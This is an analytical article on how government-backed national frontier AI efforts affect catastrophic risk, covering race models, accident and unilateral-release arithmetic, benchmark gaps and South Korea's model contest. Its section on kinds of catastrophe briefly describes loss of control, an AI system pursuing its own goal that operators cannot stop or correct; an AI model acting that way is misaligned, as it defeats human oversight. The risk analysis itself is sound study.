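# How the spread of national frontier AI efforts affects catastrophic risk

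## What counts as a national frontier model effort

A national frontier effort is a programme in which a government funds, owns or directs the development of an AI model meant to approach the best in the world. Most of these are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, code and images and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The frontier is the capability level of the best models at a given date. In late 2026, private American companies have the best models, and Chinese companies are some distance behind.

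Governments outside the United States began paying for their own AI models soon after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) listed Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) among the states directly backing one. South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and India now belong on the list too. The spread of these programmes could make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by adding developers with little experience of safety work, or less likely, by reducing a few companies' control over the technology. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on which programmes one counts.

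### Weights, compute and fine-tuning

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the program's output is good. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model's weights can be downloaded by anyone, while users of a closed model send requests to the developer's computers without getting the weights. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is an open-weight model with a listed 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active at a time (Mistral, 2026).

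Training compute is the total calculation used to produce a model's weights. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a fragment of text, roughly a word) in the training data. Singapore's government launched a family of models called SEA-LION in 2023. By Chavez's figures, the largest of the first batch had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 980 billion tokens, which works out to about 4 × 10²² operations. By the same figures, GPT-4, OpenAI's best public model at the time, had about 250 times as many parameters and was trained on thirteen times as many tokens.

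Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. It can teach a model a language or a trade, and it can also remove the refusals that the original developer trained in. Several government projects consist largely of fine-tuning somebody else's model, and they don't attempt to approach the frontier. Taiwan's TAIDE, with a budget of $7.4 million, started from Llama, the American company Meta's family of open models, and so did the second generation of SEA-LION. Most of the capability in such a model comes from Meta, and the government adds language and local knowledge.

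### Sovereign AI and the frontier

Such efforts are usually called "sovereign AI", which Chavez defined as a national policy that domestic organisations should build, run and control the country's AI, including its models, data and computers. That definition covers both a model and the roughly $44 million that France spent on new chips for a public supercomputer. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that drew on a June 2026 workshop, calls the idea "politically potent but analytically ambiguous". It suggests "AI agency" as a better name, because most governments do not expect self-sufficiency. They want assured access to foreign models and a domestic fallback if that access stops, and for many uses a cheaper, "good enough" model will do.

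Control and capability are separate quantities, and a formal treatment makes this easy to see. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, model sovereignty as a weighted sum of four capacities: data, compute, models and norms. They give a country's control over its models as

M = min{1, 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC}

where x is the money a government spends directly on models, a is how productively it spends, D and C are its capacities in data and compute on a scale from 0 to 1, and θ is the strength with which data and compute reinforce each other. They conclude that control is hard to achieve if either data or compute lags. The formula itself is a little more forgiving, since with D or C at zero M still climbs towards 1 if the government spends enough, so the obstacle is really the budget. But M measures control only. A country could stand close to 1 with a model years behind the best, and for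 most questions about catastrophe the distance behind the best is what one wants to know.

The definition has two parts, a state role and an aim. Chatham House, the London research institute, reviewed national strategies and concluded that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier, while other countries look for readiness, niches or leverage. If the definition required seeking domination, it would cover only those two countries, and there would be no spread of national efforts to discuss. Approaching the frontier is a weaker aim, which South Korea at least has stated openly. The Korea Times describes the country's project as an attempt to develop homegrown models that can rival the leading American and Chinese ones.

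### Forms of state involvement

Governments back models in at least five ways, and these differ mainly in who decides what gets built and when it comes out.

In the UAE, the state owns the developer. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, trains the Falcon family of models from scratch, and the UAE has set up a $300 million foundation to support their use abroad. Saudi Arabia has a similar arrangement with HUMAIN, a company owned by its Public Investment Fund.

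South Korea runs a subsidised contest between companies. In August 2026 its science ministry narrowed the contest to three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, after an evaluation in which benchmarks counted for less than half the points. The ministry plans to provide about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips in the second half of the year, up from around 768 in the first, as The Korea Times reported.

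A public research model is built by universities and public computing centres. The best-known current example is Switzerland's Apertus, developed by federal universities and the national supercomputing centre.

Other national efforts are private firms favoured by their governments. According to Chavez, the French government supported Mistral's venture financing in 2023 and has backed it politically since. Germany did the same for Aleph Alpha, and Canada's government led a financing round for Cohere. The company still decides what to build, but the government now has an interest in its success.

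In the last form, the state directs a firm that already leads the field. Officials would tell the company what to train, for whom and under what secrecy. The nearest recent example is from June 2026, when the US government blocked access to Fable, a model from Anthropic. That order concerned who could use a finished model, which is closer to regulation than to a national programme.

### Hard cases

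Mistral only just counts as a national frontier effort. Its public money and political backing satisfy the first part of the definition, and Chatham House notes that it promotes itself as a frontier developer even while criticising what it calls a "religious" obsession with human-level AI. The state does not run Mistral, so arguments that depend on government command mostly don't apply to it, though those that depend on government money or favour do.

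DeepSeek is the case people are most likely to dispute, but on the facts here it does not count as a national effort. A Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, founded the company and paid for its early models. Chinese law requires chatbots to adhere to "core socialist" values and requires companies that store data in China to give the state access to it. These are serious powers, but they apply to every provider in the country and leave DeepSeek to choose what it trains. The Chinese government could probably take charge of DeepSeek whenever it liked, and the US government has just shown that it can intervene at Anthropic, but being able to take over a company is different from running a national programme. DeepSeek would count if the state took a shareholding or officially instructed it on what to train.

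The state clearly has a role in Apertus, but the project does not aim for the frontier. Its makers designed it to be open to audit and to support multilingual use without reliance on foreign companies. It is tied for the highest score, 89 out of 100, on the openness index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, but openness has little to do with being at the frontier. Apertus is still a useful comparison because it shows how a publicly funded developer behaves when it is not racing.

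The UAE's institutes raise a similar but milder doubt. Besides Falcon, the country has K2 Think V2, which shares that top openness score and comes from the Institute of Foundation Models at Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI university. Both institutes are state-funded and build their own general-purpose models. The wider national ambition is also large, with $200 billion committed to AI infrastructure, although the centrepiece is a data-centre cluster for OpenAI, which suggests that Abu Dhabi is not relying on its own models alone. The institutes count as national frontier efforts, but more because of their ownership and ambition than their results.

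American companies do not count as national efforts just because they have government contracts. A defence department that buys access to a model built for the general market is a customer. The case would change if the contract paid for training a new frontier model or gave officials a say in its design. Chatham House treats Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project announced in 2025, as an embodiment of American strategy. That may be true politically, but private investors put up the money.

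### How far behind they are

By this standard, none of the models at the very top is a national effort. It is hard to say how far behind the national ones are, because the most quoted scores come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number and keeps changing. In August 2026 South Korea's ministry announced that Motif 3, from the startup Motif Technologies, had scored 47, tenth in the world and the best from outside the United States and China. On 7 September Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3, which has a harder test of command-line work and a new test built on private business tasks. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of model designs, warns that a difference between scores from two versions may reflect the tests as much as the models.

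Opper's *Motif 3* page, which reprints the Artificial Analysis scores, lists the model at 33.6 on a "previous version" without giving its number. That score most probably comes from the 4.3 series, perhaps from a slightly later release than the one used for the other rows below, because the model scored 47 on the August version and version 5.0 did not replace the 4.3 series until 27 October. The scores for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 come from the newsletter The Code, which reposted the September results.

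| Model | Developer | National effort? | Index v4.3, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, US | No | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, US | No | 53 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z AI, China | No | 44 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | No | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | No | 36 |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies, South Korea | Yes, until August | 33.6 (version inferred) |

On what is probably the same scale, South Korea trails the American leaders by about nineteen points, the best Chinese open-weight models by about ten, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro by only a couple. Comparing its August score of 47 with the September leaders' scores would give a gap of only six points, but those scores appear to be on different scales. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has since taken first place, on 22 September.

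The table has no row for Mistral because a comparable score is missing. Mistral Large 4's score of 26 comes from version 5.0 of the index, so it can't be used to measure a gap to 53. On 6 October, Artificial Analysis announced that the model had made France home to the most intelligent model outside the United States and China, which places it above Motif 3. Apertus and K2 Think V2 have no current score on the index.

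In August, the ministry also dropped Motif 3 from the programme that produced this result, citing weaker usability and applicability. It kept three teams whose models had scored lower on the index. That seems reasonable if the government wants Korean businesses to use the models, but odd if its main aim is to reach the frontier. The ministry is now considering separate support for frontier-level models, which suggests that officials also distinguish between these aims.

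### Kinds of catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass casualties, the collapse of critical systems, loss of human control over AI, or an AI-assisted seizure of power. The routes to such harm differ mainly in whose intentions, if anyone's, lead to it. An accident is unintended, as when a system that runs part of a power grid makes a mistake its designers never tested for and the failure spreads. In a loss of control, an AI system pursues a goal of its own and its operators cannot stop or correct it. In misuse, a person uses AI to cause harm, for example by getting a model's help with a biological weapon or an attack on hospital networks. In a seizure of power, the people who control the AI, whether officials, officers or executives, use it to escape the checks that normally bind them.

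These dangers have played little part in decisions to build national models. The Stanford memo found that cyberattacks, biosecurity and rogue AI agents have not been central to debates about sovereignty, where dependence on foreign suppliers looks like the more pressing threat. Although the Fable block pointed to dangerous capabilities, foreign governments worried mainly that Washington could switch a model off.

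With more developers, there are more places where a test can go wrong or a warning can go unread, which raises the risk of both accidents and loss of control. Misuse risk depends most on the least careful developer, because a person turned away by one provider can try another. Each additional set of weights also gives thieves another target. But more national efforts can also reduce risk, because a government that builds models may learn enough to supervise them well, and several independent developers make it harder for any one company or state to pull ahead.

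The size of these effects depends on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, so an attacker would seem to gain little from a model that scores ten points lower on a general index. This is somewhat reassuring about misuse of today's national models, but a general index does not measure skill at weapons or intrusion, and the scores would be less reassuring if the gap narrowed.

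A national model's lag behind the leading American models is less reassuring when the risk is a government abusing its power. Chatham House warns that governments can use sovereign AI to automate repression and surveillance, and the lag hardly matters for that purpose. An official who wants to watch or coerce his country's citizens needs a model that is good enough for the task and that nobody outside his control can switch off.

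## Whether more developers mean more risk

People who worry about the number of AI developers usually have one of three arguments in mind, though they often conflate them. The first is that developers in a race have a reason to neglect safety, and may neglect it more as the number of competitors grows. The second is that any developer of dangerous systems can have an accident, even without a race, so more developers should mean more accidents. The third is that when several developers hold a model that is dangerous to publish, any one of them could publish it. A national effort can fit one of these arguments and not another. Switzerland isn't racing anyone with Apertus, for example, but its engineers could still make a mistake.

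### Racing and cut corners

The standard model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The enmity e ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care which team succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

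The range of capabilities, μ, measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score, which is a large gain if capabilities run from 0 to 1 but a small one if they run from 0 to 10.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew their resources but had little idea how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing to a rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it now faces an extra chance ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams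 go on cutting until the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore

1 − μ/(en)

when μ is below en, and zero otherwise. With e = μ = 1, two teams give a risk of 50% and five teams give 80%. Extra teams make things worse here because they reduce the cost of recklessness and leave the gain alone. A team in a field of five usually loses, so it suffers from its own lack of care only a fifth of the time.

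The result can reverse when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team takes more care because it will probably win anyway, so most of the danger comes from races that a weak team wins. A weak winner is less likely when there are more teams. For e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

This exception is narrow. It needs a high μ: at μ = 1, with the same enmity, five teams are again more dangerous than two, by 72% to 56%. It also needs a small field. A team takes full precautions only if its capability is at least en − e + 1, and each new rival raises that bar. At e = 0.5 the bar is 1.5 for two teams, 3 for five and 4 for seven, by which point even the strongest possible team only just reaches it. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these risks for e = 0.5 and μ = 4:

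| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 3.1% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |
| 7 | 0% | 12.5% | 34.4% |
| 12 | 33.3% | 43.2% | 49.3% |

In the last column, the strongest team always wins, and it cuts corners only as much as it must to stay ahead of the runner-up. Its safety is Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is the gap between the two best teams. More teams in the same range make that gap smaller. This column is probably the closest to AI today, since most developers publish benchmark scores.

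#### How much a small lead is worth

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score wins for certain, which exaggerates what a team can gain by cutting corners. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced the certainty with a probability. They model two rival states, and a state with performance k₁ beats one with performance k₂ with probability

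exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. Take two states that start level, and let one lower its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning goes from 50% to 52.5% if m is 1, to 73% if m is 10, and to 100% in the 2013 model. More decisive races are nearly always more dangerous, because recklessness buys more in them.

Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's strength. In the 2013 model, a race between bitter enemies is more dangerous when they do. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this holds only in decisive races. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9, openness is safer until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6.

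AI may not be a decisive race. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that the race has no finish line. It also argues that knowledge is hard to contain, so a leader who speeds up often helps the others catch up. If this is right, m is low and developers have less reason to skimp on safety for a small lead. But a developer who believes the race is decisive will act as if m were high, which is enough to create the danger even if the belief is wrong.

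Emery-Xu and colleagues also changed who can cause the disaster. In the 2013 model, only the winner's precautions matter. They let the winner account for a fraction γ of overall safety and the loser for the rest, with γ between 0.5 and 1. If the states don't know their own capabilities, the safety level that each one chooses is proportional to

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − enmity)

unless it is already at the maximum. With enmity at 0.9, safety falls by 45% as γ goes from 1 to 0.5. The reason is that part of the benefit of a state's caution now goes to its rival, if the rival wins. This is a more natural assumption for national AI than the original one. A country that comes fourth will still run its model in its hospitals and ministries, and the model can still fail there.

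#### Races with many players

A two-state model can't show how adding more states would change the risk. *Racing to the Precipice* does allow any number of teams, and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds more realistic budgets. It divides a fixed pool of resources among firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. Each firm splits its share between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, more of the pool goes to speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to be disastrous. Past a critical number, firms keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that a firm that drops out would suffer from the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

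*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period from AI that automates programming to AI that outdoes the best human experts, with each lab having its own computers. In the model, the risk of catastrophe over that period is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The 75% is an input that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the changes around it come from the model.

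Even the changes depend on a debatable assumption about how danger is divided among labs. By Gan's formulas, arriving a month earlier is worth about the same to a lab whatever the size of the field (2.5% of its payoff with two labs, 2.75% with three and 2.7% with four, before any allowance for danger). The size of the field instead changes how much danger each lab has to consider. Gan holds the industry's total danger at a given speed constant and divides it equally, so a lab in a field of four causes only a quarter of it and has less reason to hold back. In an alternative version, each lab carries the same danger however many others there are, and labs may slow down as the field grows. The total risk still rises in every case Gan computed, from one lab to five, but a large part of the reason is that more labs can fail.

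Competition does not ruin safety everywhere. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, but *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that they don't race to the bottom because regulation, liability and customers penalize them for their failures. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a team is penalized for carelessness only if it wins and the disaster happens. A government that punished near misses would give teams more reason to be careful, though it might be slow to punish a developer that it owns. None of these models provides evidence of how much pressure people inside real labs feel.

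### Accidents at more sites

The accident argument doesn't need anyone to hurry. If each site has a probability p of a catastrophic accident over some period, and accidents at different sites are independent, the chance that at least one of n sites has one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 2%, which is only an illustration, three sites give 5.9% and twelve give 21.5%.

State programmes do have accidents of this sort. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a Soviet bioweapons laboratory caused an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk. They also cite an estimate that high-containment biology laboratories have about one accidental infection per hundred person-years of work. This rate suggests a flaw in counting sites. If infections depend on hours of dangerous work, ten laboratories that share the work of one should have about as many infections as the one did. The formula therefore applies to national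 AI efforts only to the extent that they add to the world's total dangerous work. Most do, since American companies have not trained any less because Abu Dhabi trains Falcon.

The weaker assumption is that developers' failures are independent. Taiwan's TAIDE and the second generation of Singapore's SEA-LION both started from Llama, so a hidden fault in Llama could turn up in both. Developers that train from scratch still learn from the same published methods and hire from the same small group of specialists, so they may well misjudge the same things.

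Suppose that twelve sites, each in a different country, each have a 2% risk of an accident. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 21.5%. If half of each site's risk comes from a flaw in a model they all share, and half from its own mistakes, that chance falls to about 12%. If the whole risk is shared, it is 2%. The expected number of accidents is about 0.24 in all of these cases, because the shared flaw causes accidents at all twelve sites. Sharing a model therefore makes it less likely that any accident happens, but more likely that many happen together. That would be worse if failures in a dozen countries at once overwhelmed the people who had to respond, but sharing could still be better overall if the shared model is safer than anything the twelve would have built alone.

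Similarity may also affect how developers behave. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a race to the bottom is more likely when firms' technologies are more closely correlated, so shared methods could offset some of their own reduction in total accident risk. The paper also describes the opposite temptation, to delay and learn from what happens to rivals. National developers are well placed to do this because they already trail the leaders.

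The formula also simplifies by giving every site the same p. If nine newcomers join three leading developers who each carry a 2% risk, the total depends heavily on how risky the newcomers are. At 0.1% each, they raise the total only from 5.9% to 6.7%. If inexperience puts them at 5% each, the total rises to 41%. The number of sites alone is therefore not enough to determine whether national efforts add a little risk or most of it.

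### The unilateralist's curse

A well-meaning developer can also cause harm through a deliberate act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want the common good and can each take a step that affects everybody. If each follows their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, because the person who acts is the one with the most optimistic estimate of its value, and the most optimistic of many estimates is usually too high. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the top bidder may well have paid too much. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example of the unilateralist's curse.

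Any one holder of a model's weights can publish them without the others' agreement. If publishing a certain model would be a mistake, and each holder has an independent 5% chance of misjudging this and publishing it, the chance of publication is 5% with one holder, 23% with five and 46% with twelve. The arithmetic is the same as for accidents, but better engineering wouldn't reduce this risk, because it comes from how the group decides.

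Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages members of a group from acting alone. According to the EA Forum, the group could vote, talk before anyone acts, or adopt a norm of deferring to the others. If the five holders publish only when a majority is in favour, the chance of a mistaken release drops from 23% to about 0.1%. The second figure is too low, because it assumes that their errors are independent. Officials who have read the same reports will tend to make the same mistake, but even a partial check would help a lot.

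The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record doesn't support the principle of conformity, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. A rule against acting alone also stops the lone actor who is right. This is a fair objection to conformity as a general rule, but it has less force for model weights than for most things, because a developer that wrongly withholds a model can still publish it later but can't recall the copies once it has.

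It is harder to see how states would adopt the principle of conformity. Many governments pay for national models so that they can use AI without anyone's permission, and under the principle they would have to seek permission before publishing those models. The unilateralist's curse also arises even when everyone is acting for the common good. A government that publishes a model for prestige or to win users abroad has further reasons to go ahead.

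Publishing findings could ease a race between developers and still give a dangerous capability to people outside it. In Gan's model, labs that publish every finding immediately stop racing, because none of them can get ahead. But Gan also warns that the findings would reach foreign rivals, a possibility the model leaves out.

### Whether trailing developers matter

The analysis so far has treated developers as interchangeable, but national efforts differ from the leading developers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chains, counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, by a looser standard than the one used here for national efforts. Chinese organisations released 79, American organisations 68, and those in the rest of the world 17. Formal models of international races mostly leave out countries other than the United States and China. For example, *Strategic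 Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models those two and mentions smaller states only as a possible complication.

#### Racing to be first

In the 2013 model, when all teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up, so adding a team known to be in tenth place doesn't change the risk. Extra teams increase the risk in the table because each one's capability is drawn at random from the same range, so any of them could end up just behind the leader. South Korea was never likely to be in that position, since it is about nineteen points behind the leaders, with several Chinese models in between.

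Most of these countries aren't trying to be first. Even South Korea, which wants to rival the best models, gives benchmarks less than half the points in its own contest.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that being behind makes people reckless. Participants who lagged were more inclined to choose unsafe development. But unsafe development in such games offers a real chance of catching up, whereas no government could close a nineteen-point gap by skipping its safety tests. In the version that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, an unsafe round moves a company forward by 1.5 steps and a safe round by 1, so a company that is one step behind a safe rival can draw level in two rounds.

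History suggests that whether a lagging country races depends partly on whether it can see how far behind it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast two cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 it had more than a thousand. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, but they could see how far ahead the nuclear powers were and stayed out of the race. Most national AI efforts are closer to the position of Argentina and Brazil, because they can see from benchmark scores how far behind they are.

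Risk also depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a strategic model of risky technologies in which a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. The countries with national efforts outside the United States and China are mostly on decent terms with Washington. A bitter rival of the United States might behave differently. Emery-Xu and colleagues report earlier modelling in which a wider gap between leader and laggard reduces the risk if they are mild rivals and increases it if they are hostile.

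A race is more likely among the trailing countries themselves. South Korea had the best model from outside the United States and China in August 2026, but France had it by October. Having the best such model can bring a company customers and public money, so developers could well cut corners to get it. Whether that could lead to a catastrophe depends on what their models can do.

#### Making the leaders hurry

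A national effort could still do harm if it made the leading companies go faster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose their speed while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible once the better of their two AI models is ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is high enough, restraint can be in each firm's own interest. The firm behind races, while the leader goes a certain distance past the safe level and then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. If the firms are level, both pause unless they are too far past the safe level, in which case both race. A distant follower is therefore unlikely to cut a leader's pause short, while a level rival's choices matter immediately. By this logic, OpenAI and Anthropic, which were level on the index in September, have much more reason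 to watch each other than developers in Seoul or Abu Dhabi.

Gan's contest formula gives a similar result. With Gan's settings, a lab two years behind three evenly matched leaders would have about a 5% chance of winning the commercial prize, and its presence would hardly change how much the leaders gain from moving faster.

Distance from the frontier also limits the good that a careful national effort could do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that cautious public entry can sometimes improve matters. UChicago Harris explains that a government project that put safety before speed would encourage private rivals to take more care, and adds that Switzerland is pursuing a similar approach. But rivals would respond to a competitor's caution only if they feared that competitor, and Switzerland's Apertus is not close enough to the frontier for that.

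Even a leader's restraint may not achieve much by itself. When one of Gan's three labs slows to the speed that would be best for all of them, the other two cut the share of their computing used for research from 50% to 35%. The risk drops from 75% to 57%, while a rule binding all three would reduce it to 6%. With more labs, one lab slowing down slightly can make the others speed up, unless the prize is very large compared with what each lab would keep if it lost.

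#### Danger in a trailing model

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable AI counts, so the follower adds no danger. Gan lets every lab add danger, but in the main scenario each step of capability is nine times as dangerous at the end of the period as at the start, and the period begins only once AI can automate programming. Both suggest that today's national models add little to the risk of accidents and loss of control. The unilateralist's curse is also weak while anyone can download the weights of a stronger model. It would begin to matter if a national model overtook the downloadable ones, or turned out to be unusually good at something dangerous, such as designing pathogens.

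The weak point in this reassurance is Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that both firms have the same safety knowledge, when in reality that knowledge is uneven. A new developer that knows much less than the leaders about testing and containing AI systems can build one it can't handle safely, even when it is far behind them in capability.

A national developer that stays two years behind the leaders will still have today's leading capabilities in two years. If the leaders have published what they learned about controlling such systems, the latecomer could run them more safely than the leaders did at first. The Lawfare argument about leaks is worrying here, because knowledge of how to build models may well spread faster than knowledge of how to control them. A country that learned only how to build them would resemble the newcomers with a 5% accident risk, nine of which raised the total risk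 from 6% to 41%.

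## Pressure to cut safety corners in state-backed and commercial labs

A developer far behind the leaders may still have reasons to skip safety tests, even though doing so can't win it the international race. Safety work takes time, staff and computing power that the people paying for the lab may prefer to use for getting results. These people are investors and customers in a commercial lab and ministers and officials in a state-backed one, and it isn't obvious which group is more patient.

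### Two arguments about pressure

The argument that state backing relieves the pressure goes roughly like this:

1. Commercial labs skimp on safety mainly because they need revenue, investors and regular product launches.
2. A state-backed lab needs none of these.
3. The state does not make other demands that are just as urgent.

State-backed labs often need revenue or investors, though a university project like Switzerland's Apertus does not. South Korea's contestants are companies with shareholders and customers, and the government's next programme will bring in more investors. According to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026), the state plans to invest 4.7 trillion won as equity so that the public can share in the returns, and participating companies must match it with private money. An opposition lawmaker put the private share at 11 trillion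 won, according to 서 (2026), *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*. A lab with that ownership would have to satisfy investors as well as ministers.

The opposing argument holds that state backing adds pressure:

1. Politicians want visible results by a date that suits an election, a budget or an announcement.
2. National prestige and rivalry with other states make delay more embarrassing.
3. Officials pass the pressure on, because they decide who gets money and chips.
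4. Secrecy and weak outside scrutiny make it unlikely that anyone will notice skipped safety work.

This argument depends heavily on the point about scrutiny. Funders nearly always want results soon, and this is less dangerous if outsiders would notice and object when a lab cut corners. Commercial labs have secrets too, but a government can classify its work and may control the bodies that would otherwise investigate.

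South Korean officials talk about AI as a matter of national rivalry. The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026) quotes a post by the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, saying that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without it could become far wider. In October he told parliament that failure of the new programme could affect the whole economy. A lab whose minister talks like this would find it awkward to ask for three more months of testing, though neither statement proves that anyone has cut corners on safety.

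### South Korea's contest

South Korea's science ministry chose five teams in August 2025, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. The Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry planned to drop one team every six months. The ministry judged applicants on technical ability, objectives, strategy and expected impact, with no separate criterion for safety.

South Korea's national AI project, known by its Korean abbreviation "Dokpamo", aimed to reach 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Because those models keep improving, the Ministry of Science and ICT resets its development goals every six months, which it calls a "moving target", according to Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation*. By August 2026, reaching 95% required more than 57 points on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Money Today's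 *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026), and the best Korean model had 47.

#### The eliminations

In both rounds so far, the ministry gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for the judgement of ten outside experts and 25 for user ratings. In January 2026 it dropped two teams instead of one. NC AI had a low benchmark score. Naver Cloud had enough points to advance, but it had used existing weights for its video and audio encoders (the components that turn pictures and sound into numbers a model can process), and the project required teams to train from scratch. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reported that LG came top with 90.2 points. The ministry then reopened one place, and Motif took it.

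In August, Motif was eliminated too. It filed an objection, saying it wanted an explanation, not reinstatement (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry published the full scores the same night. *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) reports that the benchmark points consist of 25 for the Artificial Analysis index and 15 for a test by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body.

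| Team | Index (25) | NIA test (15) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif was eliminated because 49 AI professionals, mostly from startups, and 185 members of the public liked using its model less than the other models. Without their ratings, Motif would have come second, with 51.7 points, and LG last, with 50.1. These scores are hard to reconcile with the vice minister's statement, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Government: Upstage, SKT, and LG Advance in Second Dokpamo Evaluation* (2026), that the user ratings had not decided the outcome.

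#### How many points depended on safety

The ministry has not published how many points safety was worth, but the scores put rough limits on it. Only the NIA test explicitly scored safety. In January that test was worth 10 points and also covered mathematics, knowledge and long texts. The country's AI Safety Institute helped assess reliability and safety, Digital Today reported. In August the test was worth 15 points and covered eight areas, two of which were "safety" and "social safety".

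If all eight areas had counted equally, those two would have been worth 3.75 points together. They probably didn't count equally, because Upstage had more raw points than SK Telecom (732.4 to 728.7) but slightly fewer after the ministry converted them to the 15-point scale. Safety therefore explicitly counted for less than 15 points out of 100, and most likely only a few.

Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG, and a better safety score could not have closed that gap. Full marks on the entire NIA test, including mathematics, would have added only 2.3 points and left Motif in last place. LG's relatively good safety scores did not help it much either, since it came only third on the NIA test as a whole.

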